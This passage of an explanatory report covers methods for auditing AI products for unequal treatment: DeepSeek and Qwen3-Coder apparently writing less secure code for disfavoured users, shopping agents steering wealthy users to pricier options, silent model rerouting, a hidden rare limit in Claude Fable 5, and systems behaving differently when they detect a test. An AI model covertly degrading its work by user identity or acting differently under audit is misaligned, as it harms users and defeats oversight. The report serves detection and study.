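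n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses, where p is the average of the two rates. For 19% and 27.2%, n is about 414. The table gives the chance of detecting that gap with different sample sizes, assuming independent responses.

| Responses per group | Power for one planned comparison | Power after Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
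| 100 | 28% | 2% |
| 250 | 59% | 9% |
| 414 | 80% | 23% |
| 1,008 | 99% | 80% |

With 100 responses per group, the replication would have missed a real gap of this size about seven times out of ten. The test with 282 samples would have detected it about 64% of the time, assuming every condition used all 282. CrowdStrike's own experiment was also too small for the number of triggers it included.

Another problem with the replication was its high baseline. The AI grader marked 85% of the code as vulnerable when the prompt contained no trigger, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. A reader who noticed this suspected a faulty grader, but looked through the responses and concluded that the code really was that insecure. The replicators had counted any grade of 3 or higher as vulnerable. CrowdStrike does not give its cut-off, so the two teams may have measured different things. A baseline of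 85% also leaves little room for a trigger to increase the rate. An effect as strong as CrowdStrike's, measured in odds, would raise it only to 90%, and a test with 100 responses per group would detect that less than a fifth of the time.

The replicators acknowledged that they had no security background and did not know many details of the original design. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes safeguards that would make a null result more informative. One is a positive control, a change already known to affect the answers, which shows whether the test can detect anything. Another is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a gap would be negligible and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

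A better replication could be much smaller. A team that names the Tibet trigger in advance makes only one comparison, so it doesn't need to correct for the other 119. About 830 responses would be enough, less than 3% of what CrowdStrike collected from each model. Ideally, they would come from 414 different tasks instead of 83 tasks run five times.

### Booz Allen's test of Chinese coding models

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large American defence and technology contractor, ran a similar test on newer models, comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with four Chinese models. It reported the results in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The most dramatic result was for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt described the customer as a US government agency.

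The same chart shows much smaller changes for the other models. Two Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Yet Booz Allen said in its press release that three of the four Chinese models had produced "significantly more vulnerable code", which must include the model whose score rose by 5%.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389 runs in the experiment, while the main report gives "more than 2,800". Only 1,016 runs received a vulnerability score. The company attributes this to refusals, but that is hard to reconcile with its own chart of refusal rates. Only one model refused more than 54% of requests, even though the chart covers prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China, which should provoke more refusals than ordinary prompts.

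Each model has about 200 scored runs, or seven or eight for each of the 27 trigger conditions if spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the 130% figure may be based on more runs, but the company doesn't publish the number of runs or a margin of error. In a sample of 15 programs, a few very bad ones can double the average.

The sampling method adds to the doubt. In a webinar on the study, transcribed on Booz Allen's page *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a team member explained that when the testing software finds a hint of an effect, it runs more tests than planned to establish significance. This is a reasonable way to look for leads, but it produces extra false alarms if the analyst includes the early results and applies the ordinary 5% threshold. For example, checking for significance after each of five equal batches raises the false alarm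 rate from 5% to about 14%. Testing the lead only on data collected after it turned up would avoid this.

Booz Allen chose good controls. Its neutral triggers included a restaurant, a football fan club and a hobby photographer, and one trigger named a Chinese central government agency, the natural comparison for an American one. But the company published no vulnerability scores for any of them. If Qwen3-Coder's code for the Chinese agency was as bad as its code for the American one, the model was reacting to the word "government", and American users were no worse off than Chinese ones.

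Its refusal tests made better use of mirror controls. The testers asked the models to build tools for US agencies working against China, and then equivalent tools directed at Russia. In one pair, one prompt asked for software to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the other asked for software to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. A model that refuses both may object to government or military work in general, but a model that refuses only the first is reacting to China.

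The Booz Allen appendix states that every Chinese vendor complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", and that this held "across all five vendors". Only four of the vendors were Chinese, and the company's chart contradicts the claim. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* matches the charted refusal rates to the models: 80% for MiniMax M2.5, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi K2.5, 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 2% for Claude. DeepSeek therefore helped with more than nine in ten of the requests that, according to the appendix, it always refused. The appendix's 20 prompts form only nine pairs, because two prompts about China have no Russian counterpart. One of these two, a request for a platform for Chinese whistleblowers, is the example printed above the chart.

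Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI evaluation services and technology to the US government, as Help Net Security points out, and its report calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. This interest is a reason to want the missing sample sizes and control results before relying on the numbers, though they could still be accurate. Booz Allen also concedes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, which is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

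### Shopping agents that notice wealth

The most careful of these experiments, *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models as personal shopping agents in about 325,000 trials. Researchers from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University asked each agent to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. Prices were the same for everyone, so an agent could treat users differently only by recommending different options.

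The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five two-level traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In some conditions an agent could look up the user's profile, and in others it could open ten emails. The emails had the same subject lines for rich and poor users but different contents. For example, a message titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned either capital gains of $847,000 or wages of $31,400.

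They defined a "discrimination gap" as

Δ = E[p(r) | wealthy] − E[p(r) | poor],

where p(r) is the mean price of the five items an agent recommends and E stands for the average over users. With access to the profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap on flights. Its recommendations cost $198 more on average for wealthy users than for poor ones. GPT-5's gap was $107. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with usable data.

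Priyanshu and colleagues avoided most of the statistical problems in the coding studies. They paired each wealthy user with a poor one who had the same other four traits, which gave 16 differences in price. If wealth had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. They therefore calculated the average for all 65,536 combinations of signs and counted how many were at least as extreme as the observed average. They corrected for the number of models and categories. For their margins of error, they resampled whole users instead of single trials, because the 20 trials with one user in each condition are not independent.

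Blocking access to financial information reduced Opus 4.8's gap on flights from $198 to $4. Blocking employment information instead left a gap of $224. When agents could see only the subject lines of the emails, no model had a significant gap. These results are strong evidence that information about the user's wealth caused the gap.

The researchers concede that they cannot tell whether the more expensive recommendations left wealthy users worse off. Most requests left room for taste, and a rich traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat. A human travel agent who guessed that preference and recommended such a flight might be giving good service. A difference in recommendations for open-ended requests therefore proves different treatment but not disadvantage.

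When users ask for the cheapest flight, the correct answer is the same $91 ticket for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, nevertheless recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. Unstated preferences cannot easily justify this difference, because the users had stated what they wanted. The models' responses seldom indicated that anything other than price had been weighed, which is also relevant to non-disclosure.

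Most of the large gaps became small under this stricter test, with GPT-5's falling to $21 and Opus 4.8's to $20. The $198 figure averages several kinds of request, so it is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks Opus for the cheapest flight. The measure also averages five recommendations, so an agent that listed the $91 ticket first and added some comfortable alternatives for a rich user would show a gap without misleading anyone. The price of the top recommendation alone would be better evidence. A numerical limit, such as "under $200", brought the gap close to zero for most models but did not eliminate it for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

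### From stated identity to the maker's intent

A good matched test can prove that a statement about the user, or a file describing the user, changes what a model does, but not why the model's maker built it that way. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes three explanations that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts gave the Washington Post for the insecure code. DeepSeek might be sabotaging some users on government orders, the code the model learned from might be worse for regions such as Tibet, or the model might have inferred by itself that rebellious regions should get flawed code. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code, and suspects an unintended effect of political training.

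The shopping results make a deliberate rule seem even less likely. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which users should see expensive options, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. Similar training text is a more likely explanation than three competing companies each secretly writing the same rule. A sharply defined, arbitrary gap would instead suggest a deliberate rule. For example, if a model wrote bad code for one named rival of its maker but good code for ten similar companies, an accident of training would be a much less plausible explanation.

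These results also may not fully apply to the products people use. CrowdStrike downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and ran it directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app. OpenAI said the version tested in the shopping study differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). A European researcher objected to Booz Allen's prompts on the grounds that real programmers don't announce their employer. In the webinar, Booz Allen's team replied that many do, for instance at start-ups whose code has to meet a government contract. But a deployed product can also identify users by their account, phone or past conversations. A sentence in a test prompt may not set off a rule that depends on those, or on a rare trigger the tester didn't think to try.

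## Tests on the live product with real and simulated users

Most matched tests reach a model through its API, the connection that developers' software uses. These tests can miss rules based on a user's account history, device, location or subscription tier. They also miss live experiments, in which a company gives randomly chosen customers different versions of a feature. So investigators also have to test the product itself.

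### Apps and APIs give different results

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their web apps and their APIs. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks and asked every question five times. On average, the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower. The largest gap was on a test of flattery, in which a model reads a story about a dispute and then a version with the moral roles reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the storyteller in both versions 28.4 points more often in the app than through the API.

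The researchers tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts, but this only reduced the average gap in either direction from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that each app ran the same model version as its API, which might explain part of the difference. Either way, an API test is weak evidence of what app users get.

Even this study used new accounts with memory switched off and one subscription tier per company. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had instead paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in real accounts. Answers clearly vary more among real users, but this difference in how often Tesla is named doesn't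 disadvantage anyone.

### Simulated accounts, volunteers and donated records

Researchers often use sock puppets, which are accounts they create and have software operate. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a question, write user profiles and a sequence of actions for each, then analyse what the platform shows the accounts. Because they control everything an account does, they can create many users who differ in only one trait.

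However, people reveal their traits through behaviour, so it is hard to change one without the other. For example, some researchers have given accounts a political leaning by choosing whom they follow. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates the two by letting AI agents run the accounts. A tester can then give two accounts different ages and have the agents browse identically.

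Simulated users may also be unrealistic. A new account lacks years of purchases, and a platform might detect that the account is running on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. *AutoLike* (2025), a tool for auditing social media recommendations, avoids the second problem by running on a real Android phone. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that results from simulated accounts have to be compared with real users to tell whether they apply more widely. Wang, Ho and Koyejo made such a comparison. When they simulated users by adding other people's past conversations to a prompt, the recommendations varied less than in real accounts. When they added a written profile of the user, the recommendations tended to vary more than in real accounts. Tests that rely on profiles could therefore exaggerate how differently a product treats people.

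Volunteers have real accounts, and an organiser can have them all make the same request at the same time. But they are rarely typical customers. Volunteers who struggle with the instructions drop out, and they may be the people the product serves worst.

People can also donate records they already have, such as screenshots, exported chats or browsing data. In one study that *AutoLike* describes, 347 TikTok users donated data on how they used the app. Donated records reflect ordinary use and may contain a trigger that no tester would have thought of. However, donors all asked different things, so a gap between two classes may come from their questions rather than from how the AI treats them. Screenshots are also biased because people choose which ones to send. Someone who felt overcharged is more likely to respond to an appeal than someone who paid the normal price.

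### The Instacart price test

The best-known recent test with volunteers was of Instacart, a US grocery delivery company that bought the AI pricing firm Eversight in 2022. The economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran the test in September 2025 with the consumer group Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union, and reported the results in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

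Volunteers joined video calls, where researchers helped them add the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their Instacart carts at the same time. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. The researchers ran four such tests, plus one with everyone in a conference room in Washington, D.C. The results there were similar, so the shoppers' locations probably did not cause the price differences. In total, 437 people submitted prices, but many screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong product or store, and only 193 submissions were usable.

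Instacart showed different shoppers different prices for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The same basket at a Seattle Safeway cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The report estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. It multiplies annual spending of $17,424 by the average variation in basket totals, about 7%. In the report's totals for the five stores, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive basket ranged from 4.5% to 8.4%. So the $1,200 is roughly the difference between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart regularly reshuffled customers among price groups, most households' gains and losses would largely cancel out over a year.

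Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said the tests were short, only 10 retailers ran them, and most customers saw the standard price. It also said that retailers control their prices on Instacart, but Target denied having any business relationship with the company. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge to cover its own costs, and running its own tests of how large that charge should be.

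### Did Instacart target a class of shoppers?

The test proved that shoppers saw different prices and that some would have paid more. It is also easy to show that shoppers weren't told, because Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". But the test did not show that the shoppers who saw higher prices had anything in common.

In Saint Paul, nearly all Instacart shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If 15 of 20 items each had two equally likely prices, and the software chose each shopper's price for each item separately, two shoppers would have only a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching on all 15. So the software must have assigned whole groups of shoppers to sets of prices, but it could have done this at random or based on their traits.

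The researchers found no statistically significant link with age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. The shares published for the Target in North Canton, Ohio, imply that basket totals there had a standard deviation of about 2.5%. If the other stores were similar, comparing two equal halves of the 193 shoppers would detect a 1% difference in the average basket about 80% of the time. For a class making up a tenth of the sample, the difference would have to be about 1.7% to be detected as often. A large penalty for women or older people is therefore unlikely. However, the regressions that adjusted for several traits at once covered only the Target shoppers, because the researchers had not collected shopping histories in the Safeway tests.

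The survey also left out traits that a seller might care about more. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart tells retailers they can target offers by a customer's distance from a competing store and by what they buy in physical shops. Instacart said that consumer-goods companies may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

Repeating the test with the same people would show whether the same shoppers keep seeing high prices. If Instacart assigns shoppers to new groups at random for each experiment, a shopper who saw high prices one week should be no more likely than anyone else to see them the next. If the same shoppers always pay more, Instacart might be targeting them, or it might have assigned the groups at random once and kept them. Testers could then distinguish these explanations by comparing pairs of new accounts that differ in one trait.

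An analyst could settle the matter faster with the company's own data, by trying to predict thousands of shoppers' price groups from their traits and purchases. If the predictions were no better than chance, that would be strong evidence that the groups were assigned at random. The analyst could also read the code that assigns the groups to see which data it uses.

Outsiders can no longer repeat the test because Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the programme (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). Anyone who suspects a live product of unequal treatment should therefore save the evidence before publishing.

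### Testing which model answers

A chatbot company could in effect charge some users more by sending their questions to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. No single answer would reveal this, but statistical tests can detect it from a large number of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic method. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy, meaning a copy of the advertised model that the tester trusts. The tester then compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, the distance between the service and the copy is

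D = S(service, service) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(service, copy).

If the service and the copy run the same model, the service's answers resemble the copy's as much as they resemble one another, and D is close to zero. To decide how large D must be to raise suspicion, the tester can shuffle the labels "service" and "copy" among the answers many times, recalculating D after each shuffle. Flagging a service only if its real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values limits the false alarm rate to about 5%.

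The test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked or compressed models, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models.

A company that replaces only some of the answers is much harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when another model wrote 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Newer methods are more sensitive. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the service 100 ordinary questions once each and have the reference copy answer each one 100 times. For each question, they then rank the service's answer among the copy's answers by how unusual its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

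Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or coin flips, because each model's supposedly random output has its own pattern. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how improbable each answer is under the advertised model. After adjusting for shifts that affect all the answers, such as a different randomness setting, they count the answers that still look unusual.

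| Test | Requests to the service | What it had to detect | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | A compressed or watermarked model writing every answer | 77% (median) | 5% (target) |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Any difference between two live Llama services and a local copy | 96% and 99% | 5% (target) |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Set by a pilot study | Another model writing 30% of answers | 85% (mean, for pairs the test can tell apart) | 1.7% |
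| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Another model writing 10% of answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services |

The rates are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty. The hardest substitute to detect is usually a closely related model. In one setting, Mei and colleagues almost never detected that the previous version of a model had replaced the current one, even when it gave a quarter of the answers.

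A flagged service differs from the reference copy but is not necessarily dishonest. Zhu and colleagues found that the 2024 test flagged one company's Mistral service every time because its answers lacked a space at the start. Once they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Another service openly adds its own system prompt, and the *API-TAIL* test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

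Larger discrepancies are harder to explain innocently. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with some other model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it or establish the reseller's intent.

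### Comparing two classes of users

Even without a copy of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, outsiders can compare its answers to two classes of users by using one class's answers as the reference for the other's. Gao and colleagues propose a similar method for comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones.

In the old-phone case, the consumer group would set up several accounts on old phones and several on new ones, and send the same debt questions from all of them at the same time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies often update their models silently, so if one class went first, an update between the two runs could look like discrimination.

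The group should then shuffle whole accounts, not single answers, because one account may be in a live experiment that affects everything it receives. The test therefore needs a minimum number of accounts. Six accounts can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, however many questions each account sends. With four accounts per class, there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

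Such a test picks up any difference, including harmless ones. If the app passes the user's screen size to the model, answers for people with small screens will be worded differently even if the same model answers everyone. Asking for random digits leaves less room for legitimate tailoring, but a router that assigns requests by difficulty may send those requests to one model and debt questions to another. The group therefore also has to score the debt advice itself. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) does this for resold access, comparing the accuracy of answers across price groups without trying to identify a replacement model.

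### Rare triggers

All these methods struggle with a rule that seldom applies, such as the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5. If a share p of requests is affected, the chance that n random requests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p. By Anthropic's estimates for Fable, that means about 10,000 requests (p = 0.03%) or about 3,000 randomly chosen organisations (p = 0.1%). Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 requests every three hours to avoid burdening the companies, and at that pace 10,000 requests would take more than eight days. The requests would also have to be a random sample of all customers' traffic, which only Anthropic could draw. For example, a tester who sends 10,000 questions about cooking and tax will probably never encounter the limit.

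Even a tester who encountered the limit might not recognise it. Suppose the limit cut Fable's success rate on certain programming tasks from 80% to 60%. A tester would need about 82 affected and 82 unaffected answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, according to the sample-size formula used for the DeepSeek tests. Collecting 82 affected answers at random would take about 273,000 requests. An overall benchmark would not help, because the average success rate would fall by only 0.006 percentage points.

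The test is far easier if the tester knows the target topic. If every request about training large models triggered the limit, 82 requests on that topic would be enough. If the classifier caught only half of them, the average drop would be 10 points instead of 20, and the tester would need about 293. Recruiting volunteers from affected organisations would also help. If 30% of such an organisation's requests triggered the limit, as Anthropic's figures roughly imply, nine requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one that did.

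The tester would still need something to compare the answers with. Fable's limit depended on the topic, so two accounts asking the same question would get equally weak help. The tester could instead give Fable and another strong model tasks on both restricted and unrestricted topics. If only Fable does unusually badly on the restricted ones, the difficulty of the tasks is a less likely explanation. This would still be weaker evidence than a comparison with an unrestricted copy of Fable, because Fable might just be worse at that kind of work.

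### Checking tests against ordinary users' records

A system may behave differently when it detects a test. Investigators can address this by comparing the test results with records of what ordinary users received.

In the old-phone case, the consumer group could ask owners of old phones for their past chats with the debt chatbot, send the same questions from its own test accounts on old phones, and have graders score both sets of answers without knowing which is which. If the chatbot left out the free repayment plan in 31% of its answers to real users but only 20% of its answers to test accounts, the group would need about 245 answers from each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

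The gap might come from the users' histories rather than from the chatbot recognising the test accounts. To check, the group could ask some of the users to send their questions again from new accounts on their own phones. Better answers would suggest that the account history was the cause. If the answers stayed poor while the test accounts kept getting good ones, it would become more likely that the chatbot had recognised the test accounts. The company may also have changed the chatbot since the original chats, so the group should resend some questions from owners of new phones, whose answers would also get better if the chatbot had improved generally.

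## Logs and personal data records

A chatbot company's log automatically records every user's requests, the responses and the settings in force at the time, so the company doesn't need volunteers or simulated accounts. If the log has the right fields, an analyst can measure how differently the product treated two classes of users and often find the step that caused the gap. Users also have parts of this record on their own computers or can get them through a legal right to their data.

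### What a log has to record

Besides the request itself, an analyst needs eight fields.

| Field | Use in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Time | Matches a change in the answers to a software release |
| Account attributes available to the system | Sort users into classes the system could detect, such as owners of old phones |
| Model version | Reveals a switch to a weaker model |
| System prompt version | Separates the effect of new instructions from that of a new model |
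| Classifier scores | Reveal whether a safeguard rated one class's requests as riskier |
| Routing decision | Identifies the model the router chose and the signal behind the choice |
| Experiment group | Identifies users in a live test |
| Output | Lets graders judge whether the answer was worse |

The attributes should be those the system received at the time, which may differ from what the company knows about the user. If the chatbot never received a user's age, it can't have used age directly, although it may have used the user's phone model as a rough substitute.

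Experiment groups are an easily overlooked cause of unequal treatment. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's head of growth had described one unpopular change as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups. A customer in that 2% who compared their service with that of a colleague outside the test would have found a real difference. But if Anthropic picked the 2% at random, the difference was due to chance, not to the class of user the customer belonged to.

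### Comparing similar requests

Suppose the consumer group in the old-phone case obtains the debt chatbot's log. It selects 4,000 requests about combining two loans, half from old phones and half from new ones, all from the same app version. Graders check whether each answer mentions the free repayment plan. The engineer's rule applied only to phones that had frozen, so requests from some old phones still went to the larger model.

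| Model that answered | Old phones: requests | Old phones: plan left out | New phones: requests | New phones: plan left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1,200 | 360 (30%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Larger model | 800 | 80 (10%) | 1,500 | 150 (10%) |
| Both | 2,000 | 440 (22%) | 2,000 | 300 (15%) |

Overall, owners of old phones miss out on the plan 7 percentage points more often. But the company's expert could compare only users who got the same model, find identical rates, and conclude that the chatbot treats everyone alike. That comparison controls for the model, and the model is how the unfair treatment reaches the user. The router sent 60% of old-phone requests to the smaller model and only 25% of the others, which accounts for the whole gap:

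(0.60 − 0.25) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.07.

Once the analyst has measured the total gap, the split by model is useful because it points to the router as the cause, but the split can't replace the total.

Controlling for classifier scores can also hide bias. If a classifier wrongly rates one dialect as risky, an analyst who compares only requests with equal scores will miss that bias. Conversation length can also mislead, because people who get a poor first answer ask more follow-up questions. A sensible analyst therefore adjusts for factors that came before the system's decision, such as the question and the time of day, but not for anything the decision may have changed.

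The app version is harder to handle because old phones can't install the latest one. Comparing users on the same version is a good way to test whether the router disadvantages owners of old phones. But it hides any harm that comes from the company's choice not to support those phones, so it is the wrong comparison for a claim that the company serves their owners badly.

### The Codex log of February 2026

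In February 2026, a programmer paying for OpenAI's Pro plan noticed that Codex, the company's coding tool, had suddenly become slower and felt different. The programmer turned on detailed logging and posted part of the log on the forum Hacker News, under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The posted part shows a response that finished at 20:41:12 UTC on 12 February, with "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field.

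This is good evidence of which model answered. The timestamps inside the response match the one the programmer's software added, and OpenAI could look up the response by its ID. But the posted extract doesn't include the model the programmer requested. Someone who had selected GPT-5.2 by mistake could have received the same line, so the claim of a switch depends partly on the programmer's account.

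OpenAI's own documents make the claim plausible. A week earlier, the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) had mentioned "routing some high-risk traffic to less capable models" as one use of its cybersecurity monitor. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), citing OpenAI's documentation, adds that GPT-5.2 takes over the flagged requests and that the switch appears in the model field.

A programmer can't tell from a system card that they have just been switched to a weaker model. A statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* promised to add notices to every version of Codex telling users about the rerouting. The speaker is unnamed, but the wording reads like OpenAI's. If the statement is genuine, at least some users had been getting the weaker model without a notice.

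The monitor also made many mistakes. When OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model responses it flagged were really high-risk or harmful. OpenAI had chosen to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. Error rates in ordinary traffic may be very different. The programmer who posted the log reported that the switch came back even after an identity check with OpenAI. To show that the monitor disadvantaged security professionals as a class, an investigator would need logs from many programmers, including those it did not flag.

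OpenAI later changed its approach. By mid-2026, it promised on its help page that its new safety control would not silently switch Codex to another model. Users could wait for an extra check or choose to retry with a weaker model. OpenAI asks anyone who disputes a block to send the exact message, the model, the date, time and time zone, and the request ID if there is one. With those details, its staff can find the matching log entry.

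### ChatGPT's model switches in September 2025

ChatGPT users had discovered a similar switch five months earlier. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examines 48 exchanges, sorted with help from a DeepSeek model. In the exchanges that ChatGPT had switched, technical data listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name Lex could not find in OpenAI's documentation. Other fields recorded that an automatic switcher was on and had chosen the model.

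Two of the requests asked ChatGPT to condense an earlier reply. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5. A version that began "That's amazing, Nexus" (the user's name for the chatbot) went to the safety model. Lex considered the difference proof that a personal tone triggers the switch. The result is a useful lead, but the second request added both praise and a name, and Lex doesn't report repeating the comparison. A proper matched test would vary the praise and the name separately, in fresh conversations.

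Lex's description of the router as undisclosed is only partly right. On 2 September, OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Lex took the example to mean that only such conversations would be rerouted, and accused OpenAI of contradicting itself when Nick Turley later spoke of emotional topics in general. Still, a user who had just praised the chatbot was unlikely to guess that the announcement applied.

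In a statement reproduced by Willison, Turley described the routing as a test and compared it to the way ChatGPT sends questions that need extra thought to reasoning models. According to *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025), subscribers complained that they couldn't turn the routing off and that the model switch wasn't always obvious.

The data proves that ChatGPT used another model, but not that the answers were worse. A model designed for conversations with people in distress may give them better answers, but may give a worse one to someone who was joking with a favourite persona.

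### The decline in Claude Code

Users of Anthropic's programming tool had much longer records. In spring 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of months of her team's logs. According to Nolan's (2026) summary in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, the analysis found that from late February into early March Claude stopped reading several files before making a change and began editing sooner. It also found that Claude made more mistakes and needed more human intervention. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* noted that Claude itself had written the report. This matters less because anyone with the logs could recount how many files Claude read before each edit.

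Many users suspected a deliberate cut. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports theories that Anthropic wanted to save money or needed the computing power for Mythos, its next model. Anthropic denied that its changes had anything to do with either.

Laurenzo's report also linked the decline to a drop in the amount of reasoning. Posting as bcherny, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, objected that a recent setting hid the reasoning from the user's screen without reducing it. If he is right, part of the apparent drop occurred because the company had stopped showing the reasoning.

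Some users then sent Anthropic the IDs of bad sessions. After reading five transcripts, Cherny confirmed from the company's records that one user's software had requested high effort every time. But Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected the cause was "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model set how much it reasons on each turn, though five transcripts were too few to establish this. He suggested turning the feature off, but the user who tried this soon reported similar failures.

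Anthropic's post-mortem later blamed three other changes and dated each one.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Those that kept the default |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | All those using the three models concerned |

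Users can check these explanations against their own logs. If the bug caused the forgetfulness, the forgetfulness should appear only after a long break and stop once the user installs the version released on 10 April. If Anthropic had been targeting AMD, AMD's sessions would have been worse than other companies' sessions with the same version, settings and idle time. The post-mortem confirms that some users got worse service, but this depended on their software and habits, not their identity. Willison (2026) accepted the account and concluded that the complaints "were grounded in real problems" with the software around the models.

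Laurenzo traced the decline to February, before the first of the three changes on 4 March. Adaptive thinking, introduced in early February, would fit that timing better, although Anthropic did not list it among the causes. Anthropic's staff had also struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because an internal experiment and a display change interfered with their tests, which is another reason to log experiment groups.

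Logs can't establish motive either. Anthropic said it reduced reasoning to stop screens from appearing to freeze, but less reasoning also saves computing power. Nolan reported that Pro subscribers using the desktop app could not change the lower default, while Anthropic planned to test a higher one for business customers. This was a difference between classes of users, but Anthropic announced it openly.

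### The right to see one's own data

Most AI products don't leave detailed logs on the user's computer, but people in the EU can ask the company for its records. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company must also tell them why it uses the data, where it got it, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. It normally has one month to reply and can take two more for complex requests. The UK has kept the same right.

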